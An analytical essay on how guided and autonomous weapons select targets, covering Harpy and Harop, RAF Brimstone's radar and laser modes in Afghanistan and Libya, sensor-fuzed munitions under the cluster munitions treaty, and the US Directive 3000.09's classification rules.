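A missile can land far from its target even after a short flight. In late April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a stray HARM reportedly hit a house on the edge of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria, without killing anyone. Sofia is about 50 kilometres from the Serbian border, a distance that a missile flying at 1,200 kilometres an hour covers in two and a half minutes.

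The cause of the accident matters more for the argument than the distance. If the steering failed, the accident resembles the circular run that sank USS Tang and is weak evidence about how machines select targets. If the intended radar switched off and the seeker turned to another transmitter, it would be a homing error, which a longer search makes more likely. Without a reliable technical account of the flight, the incident gives little support to either side.

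### Harpy's few owners and its successor

Most air forces with modern fighters have homing missiles that they cannot recall, but far fewer have weapons like the Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz found no other loitering munition of its kind in service in 2015. The United States had developed two, Tacit Rainbow against radars and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System against tanks, but deployed neither. Cancelled projects are poor evidence of acceptance, though they do not prove a moral objection, since governments also cancel projects because of cost or a changed threat.

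The United States did field the MALD-J, a small expendable aircraft that flies through enemy territory and jams radars without an operator choosing each one. Its task is much like the Harpy's, except that it does not explode. US policy expressly allows machines to select equipment as targets for this kind of non-lethal force.

Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, has given different accounts of how the weapon works. It told Saxon in 2015 that there was "always a man-in-the-loop", meaning that a person took part in acquiring every target, and that its current systems had no loitering mode. Its promotional material described Harpy as operating autonomously, loitering for many hours and attacking radars that transmit. Saxon relies on the promotional material. The company may have changed the weapon after producing that material, but in that case the older versions it had sold would still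 have worked as advertised.

The Harop, a later weapon from the same company, carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can look at a target before choosing it and can call off the attack. The ICRC says that the Harop can select and attack targets either by remote control or autonomously. A person therefore helps select targets only if the user chooses remote control, and an enemy who jams the link gives the user a reason to choose the autonomous mode. Buying a Harop gives armed forces the ability to keep a person involved, which again fits Scharre's view that they prefer weapons that stay in contact, but it does not commit them to using that ability.

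### Brimstone and the column of tanks

The British Brimstone missile is a useful comparison because the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a version that could search for tanks by itself, but used a different method in two later wars. According to Think Defence, a specialist website on British military equipment, the requirement dates from the early 1980s. The RAF expected to face far more Soviet tanks than it could attack one at a time, protected by guns and missiles, and wanted to replace a cluster bomb that crews had to drop from close by. Brimstone entered service in March 2005, long after the Soviet army had ceased to exist.

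According to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, the crew decides the target position, the attack mode and the distances at which the missile will start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. The missile receives these settings before launch. When it reaches the start of the search area, by which time the aircraft may have turned for home, it switches on a radar that sweeps the ground ahead in strips. Its software compares the echoes with a stored library to tell a tank from a lorry, a building or a tree.

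The crew can keep a Brimstone missile from searching for targets until it has passed over friendly troops. The missile's self-destruct distance serves roughly the same purpose as the 1907 Hague convention's requirement that torpedoes become harmless once they missed.

In a column attack, the crew fires three or six missiles, and each attacks a different vehicle in order along the line. In an area attack, the crew fires between three and 12, and each missile searches its own patch of ground. The RAF's description of the weapon, quoted by Think Defence, includes an indirect mode for targets the aircrew cannot see.

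Whether the crew has selected its targets therefore depends on how recent its report is. Suppose a scout saw a column of tanks moving along a road at 10 metres per second, five minutes before the missiles start to search. The column could be up to 3 kilometres away in either direction, so the missiles have to search 6 kilometres of road. After ten minutes they have to search 12. The length of road to search grows in proportion to the time since the sighting, whereas the area in which a ship could be grows with the square of that time, so a column is easier to find again than a ship. But buses and farm lorries use the same 12 kilometres, and a crew without a recent report is in effect attacking any tank on that road.

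Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 trial firings in 2005, and an account quoted by Think Defence gives 30 hits from 31. Both figures come from firings at suitable targets on test ranges. They show that the missile could hit a tank when one was present, but the trials didn't measure how often it would mistake a tractor for a tank. Measuring that would require a test with many tractors.

### Why British crews went back to pointing a laser

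Rules of engagement are a government's orders to its forces about when and how they may use force. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* reports that the rules required a person to watch each engagement until impact, and that fire-and-forget was no longer acceptable. The Ministry of Defence therefore issued an urgent requirement for a version of Brimstone with laser guidance for the war in Afghanistan.

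With laser guidance, someone in the aircraft or on the ground keeps a laser beam on the target, and the missile steers towards the reflected light. That person selects the individual vehicle or building. If a family walks up to it, he can divert the missile by moving the beam to empty ground, as long as enough of the flight remains. Laser guidance therefore restores human selection of the target and a limited ability to recall the missile.

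The ministry does not normally publish its rules of engagement, so the evidence of their content is indirect. MBDA's *Brimstone 18* (2018), the manufacturer's datasheet, offers an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". A ministry statement, *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, says that on combat missions in Afghanistan, and in Libya up to that point, crews had fired Brimstones one at a time with laser guidance, but it does not give the reason. CSIS, however, lists Afghanistan and Iraq among the places where the RAF used the original missile, which had no laser seeker. The ministry's account is the better evidence, at least for Afghanistan, and CSIS may be counting flights on which aircraft carried the missile without firing it.

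Think Defence gives a second reason for the change. The RAF needed a small, precise weapon to use against buildings and other unarmoured targets, but the original Brimstone was built to find armoured vehicles, and the insurgents in Afghanistan had hardly any. Its seeker could tell a tank from a lorry, which was of little help against insurgents travelling in lorries, and radar could not show whether the men in a pickup were fighters or farmers. The RAF would probably have needed another form of guidance even under looser rules.

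This weakens Brimstone as an example of a force that rejected machine selection to protect civilians, but the example still holds. Unsuitable targets explain why crews needed a new way to aim, but not a rule that someone must watch until impact. Such a rule makes sense if commanders wanted to be able to stop an attack that was about to hit the wrong people.

The change was also cheap. In a 2010 parliamentary answer, which Think Defence reproduces, the defence minister Quentin Davies put the cost of developing the original missile at £370 million and the dual-mode version at about £10 million. Laser guidance had been available for years, and the manufacturer had suggested it in 2000, but the ministry did not buy it until the kind of war changed. The dual-mode missile was flying on operations over Iraq by December 2008.

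With laser guidance, somebody has to keep the beam on the target until the missile arrives. Cloud or smoke can block the beam, and a crew that guides missiles one at a time cannot stop a column quickly. British crews could accept these limits over Afghanistan because the insurgents had few weapons that could reach a fast jet at height. A Soviet tank army would have had anti-aircraft missiles around it, and a crew that stayed to guide its missiles might have been shot down.

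Britain kept the radar mode. Crews of aircraft carrying the dual-mode missile could still select it from the cockpit, and MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. The rules limited where and how crews could use the missile but did not change what it could do.

### Both methods in Libya

The RAF had ordered Brimstone for use against tanks, and in Libya in 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was using some of its tanks to attack towns. In March the British government announced in *RAF Tornados attack Libyan armoured vehicles* (2011) that aircraft had fired Brimstones at vehicles threatening the people of Ajdabiya. According to Defense Media Network, the RAF fired more than 120 of the dual-mode missiles in the campaign, with a reported success rate of 98 per cent.

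On 2 July a crew destroyed a T-55 tank that had taken shelter in an alley. According to Think Defence, the crew used a single dual-mode missile and did not damage the surrounding buildings. This supports Scharre and Horowitz's argument for guided weapons, that better homing has given people more control over what they destroy, because a person could direct the missile at that particular tank. An area search over the same town would have required software to classify every vehicle there.

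On 15 September two Tornados attacked armoured vehicles near Sebha, about 640 kilometres south of Tripoli, and fired the missiles in salvos. Each missile used its own radar to find a separate target. The ministry said that this was the first use of the technique in combat and that the aircraft fired about two dozen missiles. Think Defence gives 22, including 12 from one aircraft, while Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* gives 24. Both say that crews had not fired the original, radar-only missile in combat before.

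People chose a specific target group, a large concentration of vehicles that NATO had already located, and the missiles selected which vehicle each would hit, much as in the air-to-air shot at several aircraft. The attack does not show that Britain was willing to send missiles along a road to search for tanks nobody had reported. A shortage may also have influenced the choice of missile, since the RAF's stock of dual-mode Brimstones in the theatre fell below ten at one point in the campaign.

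Think Defence says that the salvo attack destroyed eight vehicles, or about one for every three missiles. This is far below the 98 per cent reported for the dual-mode version, but the two figures measure different things, because several missiles can hit one vehicle and a missile that finds no target may destroy itself harmlessly. Still, at least 14 missiles did not destroy a vehicle of their own. Where such missiles come down matters little in open desert but would be the main concern in a town.

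### Acceptance that depends on the place and the enemy

These missiles support premise 1 of the argument from precedent, that states have accepted weapons they cannot recall, but in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. Air forces have accepted missiles that home irrevocably on an aircraft, a radar or a group of tanks that a person has picked. There is much less evidence that states accept weapons that search for a long time on their own, and it consists mainly of the Harpy, which few states have bought. In at least one war, a force had a missile that could search an area of ground by itself but did not use it that way among civilians.

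A supporter of autonomous weapons can argue from the British case that existing rules work. Commanders restricted the radar mode where it was risky and allowed it in the desert, without any treaty on autonomous weapons. This is a fair argument for the weaker form of the conclusion, that such weapons need no special rule. But a government can relax its own rules of engagement as easily as it tightened them, and can usually do so in secret.

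The war in Ukraine could test this. A ministerial answer of July 2022, cited by Think Defence, confirmed that Britain had supplied both Brimstone and its maritime version, and videos from that year show crews launching Brimstones from a truck. Public evidence does not show which guidance mode they used. A truck crew behind the front would need a soldier or a drone near the target to point a laser at it, so the radar mode would have been simpler, and it was designed to attack Russian tanks. If Ukrainian crews used it, Ukraine, while fighting off an invasion, let the missile search for targets in a way that Britain had ruled out in a war that did not threaten its own survival.

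## Sensor-fuzed munitions

Sensor-fuzed munitions are artillery shells or bombs that carry small weapons called submunitions. Each submunition searches its own patch of ground for a vehicle, much like a Brimstone missile in an area attack. In an ordinary shell, the fuze, which sets off the explosive, reacts to impact or a timer. In these submunitions, it reacts when a sensor detects something resembling a vehicle.

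### How a submunition finds a vehicle

A crew aims the shell or bomb at a place. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how the casing then opens above the target area and releases the submunitions. A parachute or a pair of small wings steadies each one as it falls, and it spins at a tilt so that its sensors sweep the ground in a tightening spiral. Software compares what the sensors detect with stored profiles of vehicles. If something matches, an explosive charge folds a metal dish into a slug and drives it down through the vehicle's thin roof at about two kilometres per second. Otherwise, the submunition should destroy itself before or when it lands. If that fails, it can no longer work once its short-lived battery is flat.

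The later version of BONUS, a Swedish-French shell, tests an object's heat with an infrared sensor and its height and width with a laser. It rejects a heated house because it is too large and a tank-sized boulder because it is too cold. A warm lorry is harder to rule out, and no submunition of this kind can detect who is inside a vehicle. According to Jenzen-Jones, older submunitions still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, though newer models do better.

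The American CBU-97 bomb holds ten canisters, each with four disc-shaped submunitions called skeets. Each canister descends by parachute, then fires a small rocket that spins it and flings the skeets outwards. The CBU-105 is the same bomb with a guidance kit that corrects for wind.

| | CBU-105 | BONUS | SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Bomb | 155 mm shell | 155 mm shell |
| Made in | United States | Sweden and France | Germany |
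| Submunitions | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight of each | 3.4 kg | 6.5 kg | 6–7 kg |
| Published search area | About 54,000 m² | 32,000 m² | 35,000 m² |

The figures for the shells come from Jenzen-Jones. The bomb's search area is less certain. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2003) gives a rectangle of roughly 150 by 360 metres, but it confuses the skeets with a different American submunition.

BONUS searches its area in less than four seconds, and a skeet destroys itself within eight seconds of release. Most of the time lag therefore comes before the search begins, while the shell is in the air. A search area of 32,000 square metres equals a circle with a radius of about 100 metres. A vehicle at the centre could leave that circle during a 75-second flight by averaging 1.35 metres per second, a walking pace. The sensor compensates for the shell's scatter and for small movements by the target, but a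 crew firing at a moving lorry still has to predict where it will be.

### The exemption in the cluster munitions treaty

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters smaller explosives over an area. Ordinary ones hit whatever is there, and the bomblets that fail to explode can kill people for years afterwards. On 30 May 2008 governments meeting in Dublin adopted a treaty banning them. The text from the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) then exempts any munition that has all of these features:

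- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage "a single target object"
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down for good

BONUS and SMArt 155 have all five features, so the treaty permits them. The CBU-105 has the last three, but the treaty bans it because it carries too many skeets (40) and each is too light (3.4 kilograms). All three weapons use the same sensing principle, so it does not explain the difference. Jenzen-Jones points out that a bomb carrying ten BONUS submunitions would be illegal under the treaty, although a shell carrying two of them is legal.

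Textron, which made the CBU-105, does not count the skeets as submunitions. If the ten canisters were the submunitions instead, the bomb might fall outside the ban, because each canister weighs 29 kilograms and the treaty covers only submunitions under 20 kilograms. Jenzen-Jones rejects this reading. The skeets meet the treaty's definition of a submunition because the bomb disperses them and they work by exploding.

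He also reports the complaint that the limits on number and weight are arbitrary, since nobody has shown that either one prevents indiscriminate effects or reduces the danger from duds. The complaint is right about duds. If one submunition in 100 fails, 20 shells with two submunitions each leave as many duds on average as one bomb with 40. But the limit on number does restrict the effects of a single release. One BONUS shell can hit at most two objects that nobody picked individually, while one CBU-105 can hit up to 40. A commander who orders 20 shells can still stop the firing after the third.

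The third feature matters most for the argument from precedent. According to the treaty, the five features are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The negotiators therefore counted a machine's ability to detect a target as a safeguard for civilians. This is stronger evidence for premise 1, that states have accepted such weapons, than the long service of Harpoon or Brimstone, because governments considered the feature and wrote it into law. By April 2016, 100 countries had ratified the treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2016), but the United States had not.

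However, the negotiators were comparing these weapons with bombs that scatter hundreds of bomblets over everything below, not with a missile that a person steers. Almost any sensor is an improvement on such bombs. The negotiators also set no standard for how well a submunition must identify its target, and the words "target object" do not require it to tell a tank from a bus. Germany, France and Sweden, which make the exempt shells, all joined the treaty, so the exemption may partly reflect their wish to keep those shells.

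### Tank columns and a ridge in Iraq

B-52 crews first used the CBU-105 in combat at the start of April 2003, when they dropped six on a column of tanks heading south from Baghdad. AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003) quotes the American command as saying the aim was to stop the column from reaching coalition troops. Burnham's *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb*, from the Air Force's own news service, reports that the bombs destroyed the tanks. People had chosen the column as the target, but the sensors on the bombs' 240 skeets determined which tank each skeet would hit.

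A later attack near Kirkuk was less clear-cut. Jenzen-Jones writes that an American air controller asked for 16 CBU-105s against armoured vehicles, guns, lorries and troops spread along four kilometres of ridge. The controller praised the result in a publication by the manufacturer. If each bomb covers a strip 360 metres long, 12 are enough to cover the ridge. The controller knew that enemy forces held the ridge, but an attack with 16 bombs came close to searching all of it for anything the sensors would register as a target.

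American gunners also fired 108 SADARM shells, an earlier design with two submunitions, and credited them with 48 vehicles, or about one for every four or five submunitions. Some of the rest presumably hit vehicles that had already been hit, or found no target and destroyed themselves, but the published total does not separate these cases. According to two of the division's artillery officers, commanders liked SADARM so much that they asked for it instead of massed artillery fire against stationary vehicles. The best humanitarian argument for these weapons is that using fewer shells to destroy a tank can spare whatever is around it.

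American aircraft dropped 88 CBU-105s with 3,520 skeets during the invasion, according to US Air Force figures in Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Used in the Air War*. The air controller at Kirkuk believed that the bomb left no duds, but Jenzen-Jones says the evidence from real use clearly contradicts him.

### Strikes in Yemen with no armoured vehicles

In August 2013 the Pentagon signed a contract for 1,300 CBU-105s for Saudi Arabia. US rules allowed the export of cluster munitions only if no more than one per cent remained unexploded after arming and the buyer agreed not to use them where civilians were known to be present. From March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition fought the Houthi movement in Yemen. By February 2016 Human Rights Watch had documented at least six air strikes there with CBU-105s and had found no damaged or destroyed armoured vehicles at any of the sites.

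On 12 December 2015 aircraft attacked al-Hayma, a small port that Houthi forces shared with fishermen and fuel smugglers. Villagers who lived 1.5 kilometres away told Human Rights Watch that they saw about 20 parachutes come down over the port, followed by a second group that the wind carried towards their houses. The explosions wounded a woman, her four-year-old daughter and a 15-year-old boy, and doctors amputated the woman's lower right leg. The CBU-105's guidance kit corrects for wind only until the bomb opens, after which the canisters drift on parachutes.

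One man thought that a device on the ground was following him as he crawled away. Human Rights Watch says these weapons cannot detect people. It is unclear what set off the explosions among the houses. A skeet may have mistaken something warm for a vehicle, or it may have found no target and destroyed itself, as designed, above a family. Self-destruction protects people who come to the place later, but it can endanger those who are there at the time. Jenzen-Jones asks whether, in this kind of weapon, the charge still forms its slug when a submunition destroys itself, and in which direction the slug goes.

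The reliability figures also look doubtful. After a strike on a walled compound at Sanhan on 21 May 2015, a guard counted at least 20 unexploded skeets, and a photographer later saw at least 11 canisters. Each bomb holds ten canisters, so at least two bombs must have fallen. If exactly two fell, they carried 80 skeets, and at least a quarter of those failed. Twenty duds would be one per cent of the skeets only if the aircraft had dropped 50 bombs.

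However, some of these failures may not count under the American rule, because its one per cent standard applies only "after arming". In at least three attacks, researchers or residents found canisters with skeets still attached. Jenzen-Jones explains that a skeet cannot arm until its canister has spun up and thrown it out, so these skeets had probably never armed. They are less dangerous than ordinary bomblets but still contain explosive. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) reports that experts believe self-destruct features reduce the problem of unexploded submunitions but do not eliminate it.

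A canister that fails to release its skeets has a mechanical fault, like the torpedo that circled back on USS Tang, and is weak evidence about how machines select targets. The absence of armoured vehicles from the attack sites is more relevant. A Textron spokesman said the company made the weapon to attack armoured vehicles and could not answer for buyers who misused it. Saudi Arabia admitted using the CBU-105 once, in April 2015, "against vehicles". Vehicles that drove off would have left no visible tracks in the ruins, so Human Rights Watch cannot rule out that pilots saw some. But the strikes on a quarry, a fishing port and a politician's compound look more like attempts to bomb those places than attacks on vehicle columns.

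### Watched tanks in Ukraine

Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021 that neither BONUS nor SMArt 155 had seen combat. That changed with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian artillerymen use SMArt 155 rounds in Soledar area* describes footage of a Ukrainian brigade with the German shells, and The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack 155 BONUS In Ukraine* (2023) shows photographs of a salvaged BONUS submunition. The same site notes that several videos attributed to one shell could show the other and, in *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*, that few videos can be verified.

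The best-documented strike dates from July 2024. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian troops destroyed the T-90M with a BONUS round*, a reconnaissance drone found a modern Russian tank eight kilometres behind the front, and both submunitions from one shell hit the roof of its turret. The sensors selected very little here, because a person had already chosen the tank and the submunitions only corrected the aim.

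Ukrainian crews have also dropped BONUS shells from heavy drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Starts Using Swedish 155 BONUS Smart Shells via UAVs* describes a video of one falling on a Russian anti-aircraft system. Dropping the shell from overhead removes most of the flight time, so if the crew watches the target until release, the target has only seconds to move.

These cases probably give too favourable a picture. The videos exist because a drone was watching, so they almost always show a target that somebody had already seen. If gunners fired the same shells at a wood where they only suspected tanks, there would usually be no film, and their brigade would have little reason to publish a miss. The Ukrainian evidence shows that crews can use these shells against chosen targets, but not how often they do.

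### A group in view and an area nobody has searched

Scharre disagrees with people who have suggested that the American bomb is an autonomous weapon. He argues that the pilot sees a group of tanks, judges that it is right to attack them and releases the bomb against them. She does not decide which skeet hits which tank, but she knows which tanks might be hit. In US policy terms, she has selected a specific target group. Scharre adds that if someone launched the same bomb "blindly" into an area, without knowing of any particular vehicles there, the weapon would be selecting its own targets.

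The small search area makes his first case convincing. Before firing, a drone operator can count what is in the three hectares. If the operator sees four tanks and no other vehicles, the submunitions can hit the wrong vehicle only if another one drives in during the flight. A Harpoon crew firing at a ship six minutes away would have to know about every vessel in 110 square kilometres.

When the crew has seen the tanks, the sensor locates the chosen vehicles within a small area. In the blind case, when the crew has seen nothing, the same hardware also determines whether there will be an attack at all, and on what. It could trigger an attack on a tractor with a warm engine, even though no one had considered whether to attack that tractor.

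Scharre thinks the American weapon would be difficult to use blindly because it is in the air so briefly. This is true of one bomb or shell, but a battery can make up for the short flight by firing many, at greater expense. Suppose a commander suspects that tanks are hiding somewhere in a square kilometre of woodland. About 32 BONUS shells, each searching 32,000 square metres, would cover it if their search areas did not overlap. At the price the Pentagon expected in 2002, $25,000 to $35,000 a shell, that would cost around a million dollars, probably less than one modern tank.

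The strikes in Yemen also weaken the related argument that armed forces will not waste costly munitions on areas with no known target. A CBU-105 cost about $360,000, and aircrews apparently dropped several where there was no armour to find. They may have been using the anti-tank weapon as an ordinary cluster bomb, without relying on its sensors to find targets. Either way, the price did not restrict the weapon to its intended use.

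### Whether use can decide the classification

If Scharre is right, the same bomb is semi-autonomous over a column of tanks and autonomous over an unsearched wood. The law of war already judges most weapons by how they are used. A rifle can be lawful in one attack and unlawful in another, and a court looks at what the soldier knew and whom he aimed at. For a sensor-fuzed munition, as for LRASM, the best evidence would be the order to fire and what the crew had seen beforehand, which a drone may have recorded.

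The ICRC classifies weapons by what they can do, so its definition of autonomous weapons appears to include sensor-fuzed munitions however they are used. The ICRC does not treat this as a reason to ban them, and says that existing weapons that meet the definition do not necessarily raise legal problems. Heather Roff, a researcher who spoke at its 2016 meeting, suggested that "detection" might describe what present-day weapons do better than "selection". The term fits the watched T-90M better than the blind search, where detection is the only step between an order to search a wood and the destruction of a particular vehicle.

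Classifying a weapon by its use is difficult when the decision has to be made before the weapon is used. A government that reviews a new weapon, or sells one abroad, can judge only by the hardware and the buyer's promises. When the United States approved the sale of 1,300 CBU-105 bombs to Saudi Arabia, nobody could have known which of Scharre's two categories they would fall into. The sale came with conditions on use, which Saudi Arabia broke, according to Human Rights Watch.

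A soldier who misuses a rifle still picks the victim. When a crew fires a sensor-fuzed shell into an unsearched area, the shell's sensors determine what it hits, and nothing in the shell prevents the crew from using it this way. A seller of these shells is therefore in a different position from a seller of rifles, which nobody classifies by their worst use.

The negotiators in Dublin avoided the difficulty by regulating only features that an inspector can check by taking a shell apart: the number of submunitions, their weight and the devices they contain. These features are much easier to verify than a gunner's knowledge. The rules also leave the difference between seen and unseen targets entirely to the general law of war, since a BONUS shell is exempt whether its crew fires it at a tank that a drone is filming or at a suburb that nobody has looked at.

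## How the United States and the Geneva talks classify existing weapons

The United States classifies weapons with seekers mainly by how people intend to use them, whereas the cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons based on parts that an inspector can count and weigh. The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive is internal policy that binds the American armed forces, but the department can change it without asking Congress.

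### The two classes and the clause on missiles

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" by itself. This applies even if an operator can override the system, so the Phalanx gun counts as autonomous when its algorithm is choosing which missiles to shoot. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

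The first definition concerns what a weapon can do, and the second concerns what people intend it to do. A weapon therefore meets both if it can pick its own targets but its owners intend to fire it only at targets that people have chosen. The glossary leaves this overlap unresolved, but the directive's approval rules resolve it because they depend on how people intend to use the weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones he has selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The glossary classes fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the acquisition basket.

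The rule does not count a type of target as a specific target group, so a crew that fires Brimstone missiles at any T-72 on a certain road has not selected a target group, even if the missiles recognise T-72s perfectly. The crew would have selected one if it had fired at a column that a scout had just reported.

The directive does not apply to unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by laser or wire, or mines. The table shows how the directive would apply to weapons from the earlier sections if the United States were buying them.

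| Weapon and use | Class in the 2023 text | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary artillery shell | Outside the directive | No |
| Landmine or contact mine at sea | Outside the directive | No |
| Brimstone guided by laser | Outside the directive | No |
| Tomahawk fired at a building | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harpoon fired at a tracked frigate | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship | Autonomous, with operator supervision | No |
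| Harpy searching for any radar of a kind | Autonomous | Yes |

The American classification therefore excludes the shell and the mine, two of the oldest examples in the argument from precedent. An encapsulated torpedo mine is hard to classify because, although it is a mine, it releases a guided munition that nobody has aimed at a particular submarine, and the directive does not define "mine".

### What senior review involves

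A weapon in the autonomous class normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. At the first stage they check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. At the second they check that training, tests and a full legal review are complete.

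Weapons exempt from this review include semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks; and autonomous systems that apply only non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment, such as jammers. The supervised weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in an urgent case.

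Even if a HARM and a Harpy had seekers that worked in the same way, the HARM would go through ordinary procurement while the Harpy would need six signatures. This matters for the weaker conclusion of the argument from precedent, that autonomous weapons need no special rule, because the United States has had such a rule at home since 2012, though it has often defended these weapons abroad. The rule forbids nothing outright, but it requires more scrutiny of a weapon that selects its own targets than of one that homes on a target somebody has selected.

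Outsiders cannot tell how often the review happens. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### A clause with no minimum

The word "maximize" requires a crew to do its best but sets no minimum standard for the result. If the last sighting of the target ship is old, even the best available tactics may leave other ships in the area the missile searches.

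Suppose that other ships are scattered at random and that an average of N of them are in the area the seeker has to search. The chance that none is there is

p = e^(−N)

The section on anti-ship missiles assumed one other ship per 500 square kilometres. At that density, N is 0.02 and p is 98 per cent for a search two minutes after the last sighting of a 30-knot ship. After 6.3 minutes p is 80 per cent, and after 30 minutes N is about 5 and p is below one per cent. A crew could follow the best tactics in all three cases, and the homing clause alone would not distinguish the first shot from the last.

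The directive also says the weapon must be "intended to only engage" selected targets, and it is hard to believe that a crew expecting five other ships in the basket intends this. Training, tactics and testing must give "sufficient confidence" that weapons of both classes will complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. A missile with no data link cannot receive that input, so it must end the attack. The C-802 that flew past the Hanit and hit the Moonlight would not have met this requirement.

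A rule that stated a minimum p would be clearer. If it required a p of at least 95 per cent, N could not exceed about 0.05. In the assumed traffic, this allows a search area of roughly 26 square kilometres, which a 30-knot ship could leave in about three minutes. With a tenth of the traffic, the permitted area would be larger and the ship would take almost ten minutes to leave it. Commanders would dislike the rule, partly because nobody knows N exactly, but they would have to estimate how many other ships are in the area before firing.

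### How far intention can carry the classification

The homing clause makes tactics part of the definition, so the same missile can be classified differently depending on how it is used. This raises the concern that a service could describe a weapon as semi-autonomous, avoid senior review and later let it search for its own targets.

The directive has several safeguards against this. It requires procurement rules to make officials document why a weapon is exempt from review, before development and again before it enters service. A weapon with both kinds of operating mode needs review, as does an existing weapon modified to act autonomously. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. Without that approval, a captain who fired a Harpoon at whatever warship lay along a bearing would be breaking policy as well as changing the weapon's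 class.

These safeguards all depend on someone noticing. A second operating mode counts only if people intend the weapon to act autonomously in it, so the classification again depends on intention. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but needs an operator's consent to attack. On one reading, it is an autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. If the consent step is only a software setting, a short update could move the drone from one class to the other. The update would formally trigger a review, but whether one took place would depend on how the military service described the change.

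A rule based on capability alone would send most of the American missile stock to senior review, because every missile that locks on after launch is physically able to hit a target nobody selected. The directive's section on scope covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", a description that fits many missiles its glossary calls semi-autonomous.

A supporter of the argument from precedent also cannot cite the directive's clause on homing missiles as independent evidence that these weapons keep people in control. Nobody in the Pentagon wanted to give up these missiles, and the drafters put them in the class that needs no extra review. That may be sensible drafting, since a standard that excludes uncontroversial weapons is unlikely to be adopted, as had been argued by both Scharre, who helped write the original policy, and Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version.

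### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The homing clause hardly changed between the 2012 and 2023 texts. The main difference is that "human operator" became "operator", which has little effect because both glossaries define an operator as a person. Other changes matter more to older weapons.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
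| Specific target group | Used but not defined | A discrete group; a type of target does not count |
| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets | No such rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Defensive weapons without senior review | Those protecting crewed platforms and bases | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
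| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |

The new definition of a specific target group is the most useful addition. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, which lacked this definition, someone could have argued that "all enemy radars in this valley" was a group an operator had selected. The added limit on area is also an improvement, because the risk of a 30-minute search depends greatly on whether the weapon is over an empty range or a strait.

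The 2023 definition of target selection is less clear than the old one. The old definition called selection a determination, which is a decision a person can make before launch. The new one calls it the identification of a target for engagement, but a missile's seeker also identifies targets, and the 2023 text lists "identifying potential targets" among the tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. A missile that compares three ships with a stored image and turns towards one has identified a potential target in the ordinary sense. Arguably, it has also identified a target for engagement, and so has selected it under the new definition. The drafters presumably did not mean to reclassify such missiles, since they kept the homing clause.

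Removing the rule about lost communications changed less than it appears to. The rule was never a complete ban, because a weapon that broke it could still have gone to senior review. Under the 2023 text, a drone meant to choose new targets once its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs review anyway. But engineers no longer have a plain statement of what a semi-autonomous drone must not do.

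The policy grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The Arms Control Association found the new version remarkably similar to the first and noted that it still left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. American diplomats had said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

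The 2023 text also adds rules on artificial intelligence, including tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms, but its definitions of the two classes do not mention AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) cites an official as saying that not all autonomous weapon systems would use AI. A radar-hunting munition from the early 1990s can therefore meet the American definition while a modern missile with far better software does not.

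### The order to rewrite the directive

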